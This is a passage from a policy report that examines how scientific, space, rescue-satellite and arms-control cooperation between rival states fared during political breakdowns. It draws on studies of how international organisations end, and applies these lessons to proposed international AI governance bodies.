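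The Council chose not to end CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, although the restrictions of March 2022 remain, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. A physicist employed at Dubna can therefore still work on a CERN experiment, while one employed at a Moscow university can't. Dubna is treated differently because it is an international organisation with 16 member countries. WAICO might one day keep similar links open for Chinese AI researchers, though European governments would find it harder to make an exception for AI than for particle physics.

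### The space station and the Mars rover

In July 2022 the European Space Agency (ESA) gave up one project with Russia and continued another.

ExoMars was due to launch a European rover to Mars in September 2022. Russia was to supply the rocket and most of the landing platform, so neither side could fly the mission alone. The European Space Agency (ESA) suspended the mission three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine and ended the cooperation in July. ESA now plans to launch the rover in 2028, with American help replacing much of the Russian contribution.

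That same week, NASA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, agreed to carry each other's crews to the International Space Station, in which ESA is also a partner. The American segment generates most of the station's electricity, and the Russian segment provides most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit. Later that month the head of Roscosmos announced that Russia would leave after 2024, but Russia then committed to staying until 2028. The two agencies were still sharing flights in November 2025, when an American astronaut travelled to the station on a Russian Soyuz.

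The consequences of stopping work explain ESA's different treatment of the two projects better than mutual dependence, which both had. Engineers could store the rover, which was still on the ground, but the station had people on board and would eventually have fallen out of orbit without regular boosts. ExoMars also offers a closer comparison, between two missions run by the same agencies in the same programme. A European orbiter with Russian instruments had reached Mars in 2016, and it kept working after ESA cancelled the joint rover mission, which had not yet launched.

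Even the International Space Station left out China. A 2011 US law bars NASA from working with the Chinese government without special permission, and China completed its own station in 2022. The International Space Station's partners have also become less dependent on each other, since American cargo ships can now raise its orbit too.

### Rescue satellites and an East–West institute

The clearest success is Cospas-Sarsat, a system that finds ships and aircraft in distress. The United States, Canada, France and the Soviet Union agreed to build it in 1979. An emergency beacon sends a signal to a satellite, a ground station works out where the beacon is, and a control centre alerts rescuers. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December but still launched the first satellite in 1982. Within months the satellite helped rescuers find three people whose small plane had crashed in Canada.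 The four states signed a treaty on the system in 1988, and dozens of countries now take part. China and Taiwan both run ground stations.

Any of the four founders could leave easily, since each owns its equipment, but it would gain almost nothing. The messages contain little more than an identity and a location, so sharing them reveals no secrets. More satellites also make rescues faster for everyone.

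The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, survived the loss of US government support. Scientific organisations from 12 countries in East and West founded it in 1972 to study common problems such as energy and pollution. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration withdrew American funding, and the US National Academy of Sciences left. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the US membership and raised private money. Because IIASA's members were scientific bodies rather than governments, Americans could keep taking part after their government stopped paying. IIASA's researchers later built a model of acid rain that European governments used to negotiate a 1994 agreement on sulphur.

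### New START lost its inspections first

Those cases all involve civilian work. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, is closer to the limits that some people want for AI. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. To check these limits, the two sides could carry out 18 inspections a year and exchanged data every six months, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. They also notified each other whenever they moved a nuclear weapon. They exchanged more than 25,000 notices over the treaty's 15 years, Michigan Public (2026) reports, or four to five a day on average.

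The treaty came apart in stages:

1. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed.
2. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) describes both steps. The regular exchange of data ended, and Washington stopped sending most of its own notices that June.
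3. On 5 February 2026 the treaty expired. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but the United States had not formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.
4. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. His ministry had declared the week before that Russia was no longer bound by them, as Free Malaysia Today's *Russia says will stick to nuclear weapons limits if US does* (2026) points out.

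The legal limits therefore lasted nearly six years longer than the inspections. Rivals can evidently keep a limit in place after they stop helping each other to check it. But both sides could still count missile silos, bombers and submarines by satellite. Satellites are less useful for counting the warheads inside each missile. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators in February that Russia could get ahead in a race to add warheads to existing missiles.

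The United States and Russia still warn each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, under a separate and much simpler agreement from 1988. When Russia suspended New START, it promised to keep giving these warnings. The notices are short, and they protect both sides from mistaking a test for an attack. This is probably the best precedent for the US–China incident channel, although a government can give notice of a planned missile test but not of an accident. On the day New START expired, senior military officers from the two countries also agreed to resume their dialogue after a gap of more than four years.

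Nothing has replaced the limits. The United States wants a new treaty to include China, whose arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads, but China refuses to take part, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the United States had declined to hold talks under current conditions (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Putin, Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This agreement is a statement of principle and does not limit weapons.

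The growth of a third power helped prevent two others from renewing their agreement, and Barnett fears something similar for AI if more countries develop it.

### How often international organisations end

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ended, at an average age of 23 years. But 101 of those 218 had merged with another body or had a successor, so their work often continued under another name.

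Compared with economic organisations, technical and scientific ones had about half the risk of ending without a merger or successor, and security ones had about 1.8 times the risk, after adjusting for size, region and several other features. Organisations with more members also lasted longer, though this may be because successful organisations attract more members.

The First World War is a direct test of what happens in the worst kind of breakdown. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organisation as a casualty if it ended during the war or in the decade after.

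| Type of organisation | Existing in 1914 | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 19 | 2 |
| Social | 12 | 4 |
| Economic | 10 | 6 |
| Security | 2 | 2 |
| Judicial or general | 4 | 2 |
| All | 47 | 16 |

The technical bodies did remarkably well, but the count overstates their success, because an organisation could do nothing for four years and still be classed as a survivor if it later resumed work. A gap that long would be acceptable for a body that standardises weights and measures, but it would make a body that warns of AI accidents useless.

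Some of the organisations that survived also changed membership. The commission that managed shipping on the lower Danube had its own treasury and vessels, which helped it through the war. Afterwards the victors removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from it. The river stayed open to trade, but the commission no longer brought the former enemies together.

### Organisations that exist without functioning

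Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure whether 70 organisations were promoting free trade among their members, as they were meant to. Gray counted an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook of international organisations left it out or listed it as inactive. For the rest, Gray estimated how much the members should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them and any shared language, border or colonial history. If they traded less than that, Gray classed the organisation as a "zombie", meaning that it kept meeting but made no progress.

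About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. So roughly two in five of those that still existed weren't achieving their main purpose. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, went 18 years without a full meeting of its members.

Trade is only a rough measure of an organisation's success, because members may trade a lot for unrelated reasons and the organisation may do useful work of another kind. The West African group ECOWAS, for example, achieved little on trade but became an important peacekeeper. Gray's figures show that a list of organisations that still exist can be very misleading, but we can't use them to estimate how many AI bodies would become zombies, since sending an accident report is easier than removing a tariff.

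In a 2026 policy brief, Gray suggests judging an organisation by comparing its meetings and activities with their earlier levels. This would be easy to apply to AI. If an incident channel normally carried 12 notices a year and then carried two, something would probably be wrong, even if both governments still praised it. The number could also fall because there were fewer accidents, so it would help to also track how quickly each side answered test messages.

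### Staff, rules and departures

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) examined whether an organisation's design affects how long it lasts. Of the 150 organisations in the sample, 36 had died by 2014, 16 had given way to new bodies and 9 had joined existing ones. Organisations with more than 50 staff faced about a tenth of the risk of dying that smaller ones did. Large staffs can find compromises, look for new work and lobby for money.

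Only four large organisations in the sample shut down. Three of them, the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and Comecon (the Soviet-led economic group), each ended after a huge political upheaval. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it, which is a worrying precedent for an AI organisation.

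The study probably exaggerates how much staff protect an organisation. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if they found no sign of a large staff in the literature, so some failures may look small only because they left poor records. Governments also tend to give large staffs to organisations they already value.

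Clauses that let members withdraw from the treaty or amend it made no clear difference to survival. Fighting between members made no clear difference either, but the study counted conflict between any two members, including minor ones, so this result is a poor guide to what would happen if the two leading members went to war. Organisations that used majority voting were more likely to cease to exist in their first ten years, but less likely to do so later.

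Organisations often survive the departure of a member. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024) examines departures from 532 organisations and finds that, on average, they did not raise the risk of death. The departure of a founding member did raise it. When an economically powerful member left, the organisation was more likely to survive, apparently because the shock led to reforms or united the remaining members. Some of the powerful members later returned. Their policy brief *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) counts 488 exits since 1914 and describes many of them as temporary.

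These findings are hard to apply to a global AI federation, because the United States and China would be its most powerful members and probably its founders. If one left, the organisation might well survive, but it would no longer be global. The counts of organisations also exclude arrangements between only two states, so they leave out New START and the Moscow hotline, and would leave out a US–Chinese council.

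### Do narrow tasks with few secrets survive?

Cospas-Sarsat fits the idea that rivals can keep sharing a task if it is narrow, both sides need it and it reveals few secrets, but much of the other evidence doesn't.

A narrow task seems to help an organisation survive less than one might expect. Debre and Dijkstra found that as organisations aged, those with one specific task became more likely to die than those with a general purpose, perhaps because a general-purpose body can more easily take on new work. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found no clear advantage for narrow bodies after accounting for other features, although several of the longest-lived organisations have narrow technical tasks. A narrow task may be easier to protect in a crisis but may also become obsolete sooner, which is a particular danger in AI.

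The ExoMars rover partnership ended even though its members needed each other. Secrecy also predicts poorly which collaborations survive. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia even though it publishes its results, while Russian crew stayed on the space station, which relies on rockets closely related to missiles. New START limited some of the most closely guarded weapons in the world, and its limits lasted longer than the ExoMars partnership.

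A better rule for these cases is that shared work tends to continue when stopping it would quickly hurt both sides and continuing it requires no new political decision. The space station and the orbiter at Mars were already running. Cospas-Sarsat's control centres can pass on a distress signal without a minister's approval. New START, by contrast, needed a new agreement to continue, and the two presidents didn't reach one. CERN's agreement with Russia would have renewed automatically, but the Council chose to end it, so automatic renewal only helps if nobody is determined to prevent it.

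We should not rely too heavily on this rule, because it comes from the same few cases that it explains. Still, it suggests an easy precaution for AI agreements, which is to let them continue unless a member actively ends them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that of 218 organisations that had ended, only four did so because their treaties expired. Arms control treaties more often have an end date, and a government that wants to avoid a public quarrel can let the treaty expire.

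### Governments choose what to share

All these precedents have a selection problem, because governments decide which tasks to share and prefer those that would be easy to keep sharing. Gray mentions a related argument by other scholars that states join only organisations that ask them to do what they would have done anyway.

Suppose rivals could share 50 easy tasks, each with a 90% chance of surviving a breakdown, and 50 hard ones, each with a 30% chance. If governments share 40 of the easy tasks and only 5 of the hard ones, we would expect 37 or 38 of those 45 to survive, or about 83%. A government that took this 83% from the historical record and applied it to another hard task would be far too optimistic, because that task's chance of surviving is still 30%.

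The record of shared organisations leaves out the tasks that rivals never managed to share. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected this proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, and the authority was never created. A count of failed organisations therefore leaves it out, although it is one of the closest precedents for a global body that controls advanced AI. Such a count also doesn't treat China's absence from the International Space Station as a failure of the station.

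New START is partly an exception, since nuclear arms are among the hardest subjects for governments to cooperate on. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to earlier limits after coming close to nuclear war, and both knew roughly what such a war would do. Even so, New START's inspections ended while Cospas-Sarsat kept working, as we would expect if cooperation on hard tasks is more fragile.

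### How far the cases apply to AI

Each case resembles some part of AI cooperation, but with differences that usually make AI harder to share.

| Case | Closest AI function | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat and Intersputnik | Common standards for separate AI systems | Telephone networks gain by connecting to each other, while an AI model can work alone |
| CERN and Dubna | Joint model development | A frontier model has far more commercial and military value than a physics result |
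| International Space Station | A shared data centre | Closing a data centre leaves no crew in danger, and whoever holds the chips can reuse them |
| ExoMars | A joint model that is not yet finished | A rover can wait six years, but a model would be out of date |
| Cospas-Sarsat | Incident warning | People in distress want others to find them, while a developer may want to hide an accident |
| IIASA | Published safety research and training | Private donors can't easily replace a government's compute or secret information |
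| New START | Limits on chips and training, with inspections | Satellites can count missile silos but can't see what a chip is computing |

Some shared AI functions may survive a breakdown more easily than the space station would, because engineers can copy a testing standard for free, whereas the station needs constant supplies. Plan A tries to recreate the station's mutual dependence by giving each country the power to switch off the other's chips. But the station's partners depend on each other to keep it working, and neither gains if it falls.

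The most important difference between AI and the work of these shared technical organisations is AI's military value. The organisations that lasted longest handled post, telecommunications, weights and measures, and similar matters. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes them as having "great practical value" but "limited geopolitical consequences". AI also has practical value, but its geopolitical consequences are large.

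In 1882 European states set up a conference to make their railways technically compatible, so that carriages could cross borders. The work was as routine as setting postal rates, but armies came to rely on trains to move huge numbers of troops, and Germany and France struggled to dominate the conference. It was practically deadlocked after 1914. It gained members and survived the First World War on paper, but dissolved in 1938.

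An AI standards body could go the same way. Rules for describing a model or reporting a fault might seem harmless while companies use AI mainly to write software and answer customers' questions. Once armies depended on the same models, each government would have a reason to write the rules in its own favour.
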